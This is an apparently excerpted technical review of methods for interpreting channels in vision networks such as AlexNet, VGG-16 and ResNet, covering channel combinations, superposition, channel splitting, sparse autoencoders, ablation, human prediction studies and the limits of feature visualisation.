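Suppose the weights for "wheel" are 2, 1.5 and −4 for three channels and 0 for the rest. Where the first two channels are active, the sum is 3.5 and M is 0.97, so the method marks a wheel. If the third channel, which might respond to plates, is also active, the sum is −0.5 and M is 0.38, so the method doesn't mark a wheel. The negative weight can therefore prevent the method from marking a plate as a wheel.

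The method uses training photographs to learn the weights and choose the best single channel, then computes IoU for the combination and the single channel on separate validation photographs. Both scores use only photographs that contain the label, so a combination for wheels is not penalized for responding to plates in pictures without wheels. The comparison therefore tests how well a combination covers a part much more than whether it responds to anything else.

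On average, combinations of channels did better than single channels for every type of label. The table gives the share of labels for which the learned combination did at least as well as the best single channel in AlexNet.

| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| outline the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| say whether the image contains it | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

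For about a quarter of the labels, a single channel in the last layer gave a better outline than the learned combination. A combination can copy any channel by setting all the other weights to zero, so the worse results must come from how the weights were learned. Fong and Vedaldi found that most of these labels had only 10 to 100 training photographs, which led to overfitting, or covered less than 1% of an image on average. Small parts are prone to both problems.

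To see how many channels a concept needs, Net2Vec kept only the channels with the largest weights and learned new weights for those. Average IoU peaked at 8 of the 256 channels for parts and at 16 for whole objects, and for parts it fell with more channels. A more stable way of learning the weights might benefit from more than 8, but the result suggests that part information in AlexNet's last convolutional layer is concentrated in fairly few channels. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) later used a 16-channel version of Net2Vec as one of its baselines.

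Fong and Vedaldi repeated the comparison on conv5_3 of VGG-16 and on the last layer of GoogLeNet, using versions trained on ImageNet and on Places365. For the networks trained with labels, including AlexNet, combinations of channels improved performance by a factor of 2 to 4. The paper's text gives no separate figure for VGG-16, either overall or for parts. For versions of AlexNet trained without class labels, the factor was 5 to 6, which suggests that these networks spread concepts over more channels.

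Fong and Vedaldi found that GoogLeNet did worse than VGG-16 when both were tested at their last layer, where GoogLeNet has a 7×7 grid and VGG-16 has a 14×14 grid. An earlier GoogLeNet layer with a 14×14 grid did better than VGG-16. Which architecture does better can therefore depend on the grid alone, which supports testing ResNet-101 at the end of conv4 when comparing it with VGG-16. Fong and Vedaldi did not test a residual network.

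Single channels still matter within a combination. For 82% of the labels, the channels that matched the label well on their own also tended to receive larger weights in AlexNet's last layer. But one channel was often useful for many labels. Channel 66 was among the best for sheep, horses and cows, apparently because it responds to the torso of a grazing animal.

Different concepts can also have similar learned weights. For outlining, the weights for "wheel" were closest to those for "bicycle", with a cosine similarity of 0.86, where 1 means that two sets of weights point in the same direction. A combination of channels that works well for wheels may therefore partly represent bicycles.

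### Six concepts in four channels

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, give two possible reasons why a channel becomes polysemantic. One is that the network represents concepts along directions that don't line up with its channels, as in a layer after a random rotation. But in the rotation experiment, AlexNet's original channels matched far more labels than the rotated ones, which is evidence against this as a full explanation for that network.

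The second is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has channels by letting concepts share channels. In this invented layer, each of six concepts activates a different pair of the four channels.

| Concept | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | 1 + 2 − 3 − 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wheel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| head | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| leg | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
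| window | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| leaf | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| lettering | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Every channel responds equally to three concepts, so none would count as a part detector. But the weighted sum in the last column picks out wheels, and similar sums pick out the other five concepts.

This works only if concepts seldom appear together. If a wheel and lettering activate the same cell, all four channels are active and the sum is 0, so the wheel goes undetected. A head and a leaf together produce the same activations, so no later layer could tell the two cases apart. Superposition should therefore mostly involve concepts that rarely occur together, such as a bird's beak and a car mirror, an example given by Hesse and colleagues.

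Some evidence from trained networks fits this account. To measure a channel's polysemanticity, Dreyer and colleagues split the image crops that activate it most strongly into two groups and checked how much the groups' average CLIP vectors differ. ResNet-18, whose last layer has 512 channels, scored higher than wider networks. The researchers suggest that a narrow layer has to superimpose concepts because it has too few channels. But ResNet-18 is also shallower and less accurate, so width may not be the only reason.

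They also found that penalising activations during training, so that fewer channels are active at once, made channels less polysemantic. Training can therefore change how polysemantic channels are, even when the architecture is fixed.

The images that activate a channel most strongly don't always show whether it is polysemantic. The AlexNet channel for wheels, legs and paws may combine three separate patterns or respond to one shape that all three share. The previous layer can help distinguish these cases, because the channel is likely responding to a shared shape if wheels and legs activate it through the same inputs, and probably combines two concepts if the inputs differ.

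### Splitting a polysemantic channel

Hesse and colleagues turned this idea into a method and tested it on the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They first looked for channels that matter for two or more classes. For each of those classes, they calculated how much every channel in the previous layer contributes to the channel. If the lists of contributions for two classes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, they treated the channel as polysemantic. Channel 1660, which responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, had a similarity of 0.47.

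To split such a channel, they sort its inputs into three groups: those mainly for clocks (P), those mainly for cauliflowers (Q) and the rest (R). The new clock channel receives P and R, and the new cauliflower channel receives Q and R. Since R now counts twice, a third channel receives only R and is subtracted:

(P + R) + (Q + R) − R = P + Q + R.

The total equals the original activation for every image, so the network's predictions don't change. Suppose a photograph of a clock contributes 4 through P, 0 through Q and 1 through R. The three new channels then have values of 5, 1 and 1, and 5 + 1 − 1 gives the original 5.

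The team split all the channels that met their criterion and tested the result on validation photographs. The figures are average activations as a percentage of the original channel's activation.

| Photographs | First new channel | Second new channel | Subtracted channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| first class | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| second class | −21% | 125% | 0% |

Each new channel responds to one class and hardly to the other, even on photographs the method had not used. This is a good result, but it was made more likely because the method selects channels whose inputs differ between the two classes and then splits them along that same difference. The method also needs class labels, handles only two concepts at a time, and separates classes rather than parts. It might separate car wheels from horse heads in the same way, but separating a car's wheels from its headlights would need a different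 criterion, because both belong to the same class.

### Sparse autoencoders and exact splitting

Sparse autoencoders look for concepts in a whole layer at once. An autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to reproduce its input. Here the input is the layer's activation vector x, and the autoencoder rewrites it as a larger number of features z, nearly all of them zero. In a common form,

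z = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz,

where x̂ is the reconstruction and training adjusts W, b and D to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises active features, with λ setting the balance. In the four-channel example, an autoencoder with six features could learn one feature for each pair of channels, provided that most cells show only one concept.

Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but their reconstruction is only approximate. Hesse and colleagues raise this objection and add that the method doesn't explain the network's own channels.

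In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) extended exact splitting so that it needs no class labels. For one channel or unit, they collect the image positions that activate it most strongly and compute each input's contribution, which is its weight times its activation. They group positions with similar contributions, using a clustering method that determines the number of groups automatically. They then replace the unit with one subunit per group and divide each incoming weight among the subunits. For example, an input weight of 0.6 goes entirely to the ocean subunit if the input matters only for oceans, but is split into 0.2 per subunit if it matters equally for oceans, dogs and violins. The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so their activations add up to the original activation.

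Their main test used DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them as a sequence instead of using stacked convolutions. The layer has 768 units, and the autoencoders had eight times as many features.

| Method | Similarity of strongest images | Activity predicted by one concept | Classification accuracy | Agreement between runs |
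|---|---|---|---|---|
| original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% | n/a |
| basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6% | 13% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder (2025) | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% | 78% |
| Archetypal autoencoder (2025) | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% | 87% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% | 92% |

The second column measures how similar the layer's activations are across the images that activate a unit most. The third is the correlation, times 100, between a unit's activity on new images and the activity that its best single concept predicts. This test is more demanding because it also covers weak responses. Even DUNE reaches only 34, so a typical subunit is still far from detecting one nameable concept cleanly.

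The last column matters for claims about what a network contains, because a feature that appears in only one of two runs is weak evidence of a concept that the network itself separates. The basic autoencoder found almost entirely different features when the team retrained it on the same data from a new random start. The newer autoencoders are much more consistent.

Three vision-language models rated the top images of Semi-NMF's units as more coherent than those of DUNE's. Semi-NMF is an older technique that writes activations as sums of learned components, but Semi-NMF's reconstruction of the activations reduced accuracy to 78.3%. DUNE also has drawbacks: its subunits can take negative values, and because it treats each unit separately, several units may yield subunits for the same concept.

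These results concern concepts in general and include no test against the outlines of object parts. DUNE as published also handles only fully connected layers and 1×1 convolutions. It could split the 1×1 layer at the end of a ResNet-101 block, but the shortcut connection would then add earlier responses to that layer's output. The method would have to be extended to handle VGG-16's 3×3 layers.

### Does the combination belong to the network?

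A learned combination of channels can find a part that the network itself never separates. With 512 adjustable weights and labelled outlines, a researcher may build a wheel detector from partial information scattered across channels, even if no later layer combines it that way. Dreyer and colleagues point out that a linear classifier trained on activations shows only that the network encodes a concept, not that the network uses it.

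Testing on separate photographs rules out the simplest version of this problem, in which the weights fit only the training examples. Fong and Vedaldi's failures with rare labels show that this does happen. But a combination of channels can still do well on new photographs even if the network doesn't use it.

Wang and colleagues formed their visual concepts by clustering VGG-16's activations without part labels. They used the labels only to pick the best cluster for each part, as they did for single channels. Because the labels didn't determine how channels were combined, the clusters' lead over single channels reflects structure already present in the activations. The supervised classifier's further gain, from 45 to 58 for car keypoints, is harder to interpret. Some of it may come from structure that the clusters missed, and some may come from the labels.

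A random baseline is also useful. Bağcı and colleagues divided each unit's weights into random groups and got much worse scores on all three of their measures of how well units match single concepts, so having more units was not enough. The equivalent for Net2Vec would be to learn weights for an untrained network, or for outlines swapped between photographs. Neither the Net2Vec nor the visual concepts comparison includes an untrained network.

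Exact splitting partly answers the objection, since every weight in a subunit comes from the original network and the researcher adds only the division into groups. That division can still be arbitrary, because later layers receive only the sum of the subunits' outputs.

Finding out whether the network uses a combination of channels requires testing the combination's effect on the output. TCAV learns a direction in activation space that separates images with a concept from images without it, then checks whether a small step in that direction raises a class score. If a step towards "wheel" raises the score for "car" in most car photographs, the classifier is sensitive to that direction. A random direction serves as the control.

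Bağcı and colleagues intervened more strongly, in a model that writes captions for photographs. They chose the subunits that most supported the answer "yes" to a question such as "Is there a cake in the image?" and suppressed them. In one example, the cake disappeared from the caption while the rest of the scene remained. The team scored each setting by multiplying the share of target objects removed by the share of other objects kept. Over 2,955 image-object pairs, the best setting scored 38.9 out of 100, about the score it would get by removing 62% of the targets and keeping 62% of the other objects. The subunits clearly affect the output, but they are far from controlling one object each.

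ResNet-101's wider layer has more chance matches with parts than VGG-16's, and searching for combinations of channels increases this advantage. There are about 10¹⁷ ways to choose eight channels from conv5_3 of VGG-16 and about 65,000 times as many ways to choose eight from the end of ResNet-101's conv5. A fair test therefore needs to search equal numbers of channels in both networks and use new photographs to test the combinations it finds, as with single channels. If ResNet-101 matched VGG-16 in that test despite having fewer single-channel detectors, it would still represent the parts, but across more channels.

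## What a matching channel map does not show

Suppose a channel passes the overlap test for wheels on held-out photographs and scores well above a baseline of shuffled masks. Its highest activations then fall on wheels. But the channel may also respond to other things at lower activation levels, the car around the wheel may cause the response, and later layers may hardly use the channel. Each of these possibilities has to be tested separately.

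### Below the strongest activations

Network Dissection keeps the top 0.5% of a channel's values, and displays of a channel's strongest images use even fewer. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduced the labelling method of that name, examines weaker activations in an appendix. It shows random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations for the most interpretable channels of a scene-trained ResNet-18 and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The labels fitted the top 0.1% well, but images in the top 1% and 5% began to show quite different things, only slightly related to the label. Labels for colours fitted these images better than labels for higher-level concepts did.

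When a part is rare, some photographs without it will unavoidably appear in the top 5% for its channel. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, so the top 5% is 2,500. If only 400 photographs show a wheel, even a perfect wheel channel has at least 2,100 photographs without wheels in its top 5%. The channel is still a good detector if it responds much more weakly to those photographs, for example if wheels produce values around 20 and everything else stays below 2.

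*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) examined 100 random channels of ResNet-18 and labelled each one using different shares of its activations, from 0.5% to 50%. Including more of the high activations led to more colour labels and fewer scene labels. The lowest activations gave yet another mix of labels. The ranking of two networks could therefore depend on how much of their channels' activity a tester includes.

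To sample the whole range, one can space the samples evenly by rank or by activation value. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) tried both when visualising directions in a network's activation space. Spacing the samples evenly by value was more informative, because most activations are at or near zero and spacing by rank uses up most of the samples there.

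When the bands are spaced by value, the tester has to weight each band by the number of photographs in it. In this invented example, the tester has 10,000 photographs and samples 20 from each band.

| Peak activation | Photographs in the band | Sampled photographs with wheels | Estimated photographs with wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 20 | 30 | 20 of 20 | 30 |
| 12 to 16 | 50 | 16 of 20 | 40 |
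| 8 to 12 | 120 | 8 of 20 | 48 |
| 4 to 8 | 400 | 3 of 20 | 60 |
| 0 to 4 | 9,400 | 0 of 20 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 8, only 118 of 200 photographs show wheels (59%), even though the top band looks perfect, and the channel misses about a third of the estimated 178 photographs with wheels. The result for the bottom band is the least certain. If 14% of the photographs in that band showed wheels, a sample of 20 would contain none about one time in twenty, and the channel would have missed another 1,300 photographs. Ruling out more than 100 misses in that band would take a sample of about 280.

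Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, published the full spread of values for one channel. They used VGG-16 trained on Places365, whose labels name scenes, not objects. Channel 150 of conv5_3 matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 0.09. Its peak activations were much higher on 1,000 ImageNet photographs of aeroplanes than on 1,000 others. With a cut-off of 23.4, the channel had a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, the average of the share of aeroplanes it detects and the share of other photographs it rejects.

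That result is impressive for a channel that never had an aeroplane label, but a high activation is still not a reliable sign of an aeroplane. If 85.6% of aeroplane photographs exceed the cut-off and 85.6% of other photographs fall below it, the channel would exceed the cut-off in about 86 of the 100 aeroplane photographs in ImageNet's validation set and in about 7,200 of the others. With a cut-off that only 1% of the others exceeded, it would detect about 72 aeroplanes and still produce about 500 false alarms.

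*ChannelExplorer* (2025) describes a tool that makes it easier to look beyond the images that activate a channel most strongly. The tool draws a heatmap with a row for each channel and a column for each image. It groups the images by class, so a channel that responds to a whole class shows up as a stripe. Testing for parts would require grouping the images by part label instead.

### The wheel or the car around it

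In a late layer, each cell of a channel map has a receptive field wide enough to include the area around a wheel, so a channel can peak at the wheel because of the surrounding car. If every wheel in the test photographs is on a vehicle, the overlap score can't distinguish this from a response to the wheel itself.

To test what a matching channel map does not show, a tester can edit the photographs to cover the part, show it alone or move it elsewhere. In this invented example, three channels respond equally to a wheel on a car. The numbers are their activations at the wheel, or at the place where it was.

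| Picture | Responds to the wheel | Responds to the car | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| wheel on a car | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| the same car, wheel covered | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| the same car, door covered | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| wheel alone on a grey background | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| wheel pasted into a meadow | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Covering the wheel identifies the channel that responds to the car but does not distinguish the other two channels, which both drop to zero. Showing the wheel alone or in a meadow does distinguish them. Pasting the wheel onto the car's roof also tests position, because the peak of a channel that responds to the wheel's appearance should move with the wheel.

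The edits themselves can change the activation. A black block adds sharp edges and may leave the part's outline visible, and a pasted wheel adds a border. Repeating the test with grey, blurred and textured blocks helps, as does covering an equally large area elsewhere. If the activation drops just as much when the block covers a door, the drop isn't specific to the wheel.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling*, added a small module to most of the convolutional layers in VGG-16 and trained the network further on ImageNet. The module switches each channel on or off for each photograph. The network's accuracy hardly changed, at 71.51% compared with 71.59%. They then put black blocks over the wheels of cars, bicycles and motorcycles, and over the eyes, noses and mouths of cats, and noted which channels switched off.

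Covering a car's wheels switched off channels 131, 410 and 474 in the twelfth convolutional layer, though the channels' active regions lay on different parts of the wheel. Channel 410 also switched off when the wheels of bicycles and motorcycles were covered. Channel 385 in the eleventh layer switched off when a block covered a cat's eyes, nose or mouth, so it seems to depend on the whole face. In the twelfth layer, channel 76 switched off only when the mouth was covered, and channel 205 only when the nose was. An overlap test could easily have labelled channel 385 "nose" or "eye", since its active region includes both.

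The result applies less directly to an ordinary VGG-16. The added module decides which channels to switch off before the convolution, using only each input channel's average over the whole picture. A channel may therefore switch off because the block changed those averages in some other way, and not because the channel stopped responding at the wheel. The training also pushed channels to respond to particular categories. Li and colleagues focused on the three channels that overlapped best with the part, and they ran no control with blocks elsewhere. It would be fairly simple to repeat the experiment on the standard network, measuring each channel's actual activation.

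### Testing use by ablation

Ablation, which sets a channel's map to zero, tests whether the network uses the channel. In AlexNet, only 40% of the channels that ablation showed to matter most for a class matched a part.

Bau and colleagues tested the effect of removing channels from conv5_3, a layer with 512 channels, in their scene-trained VGG-16. For each class, they measured how accurately the network distinguished it from all the others, where chance is 50%. They ranked the channels by how much removing each one reduced that accuracy on training photographs, then removed groups of channels and measured the effect on validation photographs.

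| Channels removed | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| the other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important channels matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Results were similar for other classes. Removing a class's 20 most important channels reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. A small group of channels therefore accounts for most of the network's ability to recognise each class.

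An accuracy near 50% doesn't necessarily mean that the information is gone. If removing the channels lowers the ski-resort score in every photograph, the network may label almost none of them "ski resort". It would then classify nearly all the other photographs correctly and nearly all the ski resorts incorrectly, which averages to about 50%, even if the ski-resort score were still higher for ski resorts than for the other photographs.

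The examples also involve whole objects and materials more than parts. Channels in conv5_3, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, matched 51 kinds of object and 22 parts. Channels in conv5_1, two layers earlier, matched 28 kinds of object and 25 parts, so the last convolutional layer isn't necessarily the best place to look for parts in VGG-16. Channels important to many classes tended to match their labels better than channels important to one class or none.

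### Overall accuracy and single classes

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had reached a less encouraging conclusion about selective channels. They measured how much a channel favours one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

μ_max is the channel's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. Averages of 6 and 2 give a selectivity of 4/8 = 0.5.

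Morcos and colleagues removed channels one at a time from an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Removing highly selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In the CIFAR-10 network it tended to do less, with a correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and damage, mostly because of the early layers. They warned that explaining networks through their most selective channels may be misleading.

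*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* measured how removing individual channels affects accuracy on each class. In AlexNet trained on scenes, removing a channel that responds to beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class.

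These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. Overall accuracy is the average over 365 classes, so drops of 23 and 15 points in two classes lower it by only 38/365, or about 0.1 points. Small gains in other classes can offset some of that loss. The ablation study confirmed that removing more selective channels tended to cause smaller drops in overall accuracy, but also found larger drops in the class each channel affected most.

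For parts, the class-wise measure is better, because a wheel channel should matter for recognizing cars and bicycles and hardly at all for dogs. In one of the study's examples, removing a wheel channel from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet did indeed do the most damage to classes in which wheels are an important part. However, picking the worst-hit class afterwards exaggerates the effect, since with several hundred classes, at least one will drop somewhat by chance.

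Predicting the class in advance avoids that problem. The researchers trained a simple classifier on channels from three copies of AlexNet to predict which class each channel's removal would hurt most. Given only a channel's IoU with each label, the classifier was right for 38.67% of the channels in two other copies. A random guess among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time. A channel's match with a concept therefore gives some information about its use, though the classifier was still wrong for most channels.

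Class selectivity also doesn't measure whether a channel responds selectively to a part. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. A leg channel that averages 6 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle has a μ_rest of 30/9 = 3.3 and a selectivity of only 0.29, even if it responds to nothing but legs. A channel for a texture found only on frogs would score 1. Morcos and colleagues note that their results may not apply to channels selective for features.

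### What ablation can miss

If two channels both respond to wheels, removing one may change little because the other still provides the same information. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out this limitation of ablation and note that it also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective channels. They therefore added a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises class selectivity.

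Penalising selectivity raised the test accuracy of ResNet-18 by more than 2 percentage points on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. In ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, it reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 percentage points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested, including one resembling VGG-16. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) adds that lower selectivity made networks more robust to corrupted images, and suggests that selectivity in single channels may be a misleading guide to how networks work.

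The experiments show that a network can classify well without class-selective channels, but an ordinary network that has such channels may still rely on them. Because the experiments tested selectivity for classes, they don't show whether a network needs channels that respond to parts.

Removing channels doesn't always lower accuracy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed 10% or 25% of the channels in each convolutional layer of VGG-19, and some of these removals raised it. The effect also depends on what replaces the removed activations. In CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that replacing activations with their average did more damage than setting them to zero.

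The comparison of VGG-16 with ResNet-101 also depends on where a channel is zeroed. Zeroing it at a residual block's output removes everything earlier blocks added to it, although later blocks in the stage may add to it again, while zeroing it in the branch removes only that block's contribution. Batch normalisation also complicates the comparison, because the class-wise ablation study found that it reduced the damage from removing single channels in AlexNet. If removing single channels did less damage in ResNet-101 than in the original VGG-16, batch normalisation could be the reason.

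Ablation alone also doesn't show that the network uses a channel as a wheel detector. A tester could remove the channel once with the wheels visible and once with them covered. If removing it lowers the car score by 5 when the wheels are visible and by 0.5 when they are covered, the channel's contribution depends on the wheels. If the score falls by 5 both times, the network must be using something else that the channel responds to.

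### Whether people can predict the response

A convincing set of pictures can make people feel that they understand a channel. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this understanding in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They showed participants nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new photographs activated it more, so guessing would be right half the time.

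More than 1,900 people judged 767 channels and similar units from nine networks: GoogLeNet, DenseNet-201, WideResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, three versions of ResNet-50 and two vision transformers. Neither VGG-16 nor ResNet-101 was included, so the experiment can't show which of the two has more understandable channels. With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time, with little difference between networks. They did slightly worse on the newest architectures, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, than on GoogLeNet, the oldest. If people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it about 60% of the time.

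This version of the task was the easiest possible because the two new photographs came from the extreme ends of the channel's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50 and a CLIP-trained ResNet-50 with photographs from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th, and the channels that people predicted well in the easy task were not necessarily the ones they predicted well in the harder tasks. The activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, so the team found no sign that the harder photographs produced a separate kind of response. People had learned how the channel responds at its extremes but little about the rest of its range.

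Even a perfect score wouldn't confirm a part label. If the strong examples all show cars, a participant who thinks the channel responds to cars will choose a car over a meadow as reliably as one who thinks it responds to wheels. Testing the label "wheel" requires pairs on which these two participants would choose differently, such as a car with hidden wheels and a wheelbarrow.

### When synthesised images mislead

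Feature visualisation starts from a noise image and repeatedly changes its pixels to increase a channel's activation. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies this method to ResNet50V2 and other networks, and describes the deeper channels of ResNet50V2 as emphasising coherent shapes and meaningful object parts. But an image that looks like a wheel doesn't show how the channel responds to photographs of wheels.

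Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a network can be deliberately altered so that a unit's visualisation doesn't match what the unit responds to in photographs. They added a small classifier to Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet) that distinguishes photographs from synthesised images. Its output switches between two signals, so that a unit responds to feathers in photographs, but visualising it produces a picture of a doughnut. They could rearrange the visualisations of the whole last layer this way, while accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

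A second method, which needs no classifier, relies on the fact that synthesised images usually produce much higher activations than photographs. The team added a signal to a layer of ResNet-50 that stays at zero for photographs and turns on only at these higher activations. The images synthesised for all 512 channels in the layer were then nearly identical, and the network's accuracy did not change.

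The researchers also tested an unmodified Inception-V1, which is relevant here because a standard VGG-16 is unlikely to have been tampered with. They synthesised an image for each class output and compared the activations it caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs of the class. On their similarity scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means no more similar than photographs of different classes. The values stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A synthesised image and a photograph can therefore produce the same class output through largely different activations. The test used class outputs, whose correct labels are known, so it provides only indirect evidence about channels for parts.

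The researchers also proved that knowing where a function reaches its maximum and minimum gives very little information about its other values. For example, two channels could both reach 100 on the same synthesised wheel, while one gives 10 for photographed wheels and the other gives 10 for photographed faces. Without strong assumptions about the network, someone using the visualisation can't even be sure of guessing correctly whether a photograph's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

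The proof shows that synthesised images are not guaranteed to be informative, but they may still be informative in practice. In Zimmermann and colleagues' easy task, people using synthesised images predicted responses better than chance, though less well than with photographs. When the photographs to be judged were less extreme, accuracy fell close to chance. Geirhos and colleagues recommend combining synthesised images with real ones, and using them to form ideas about a channel, not to confirm those ideas.
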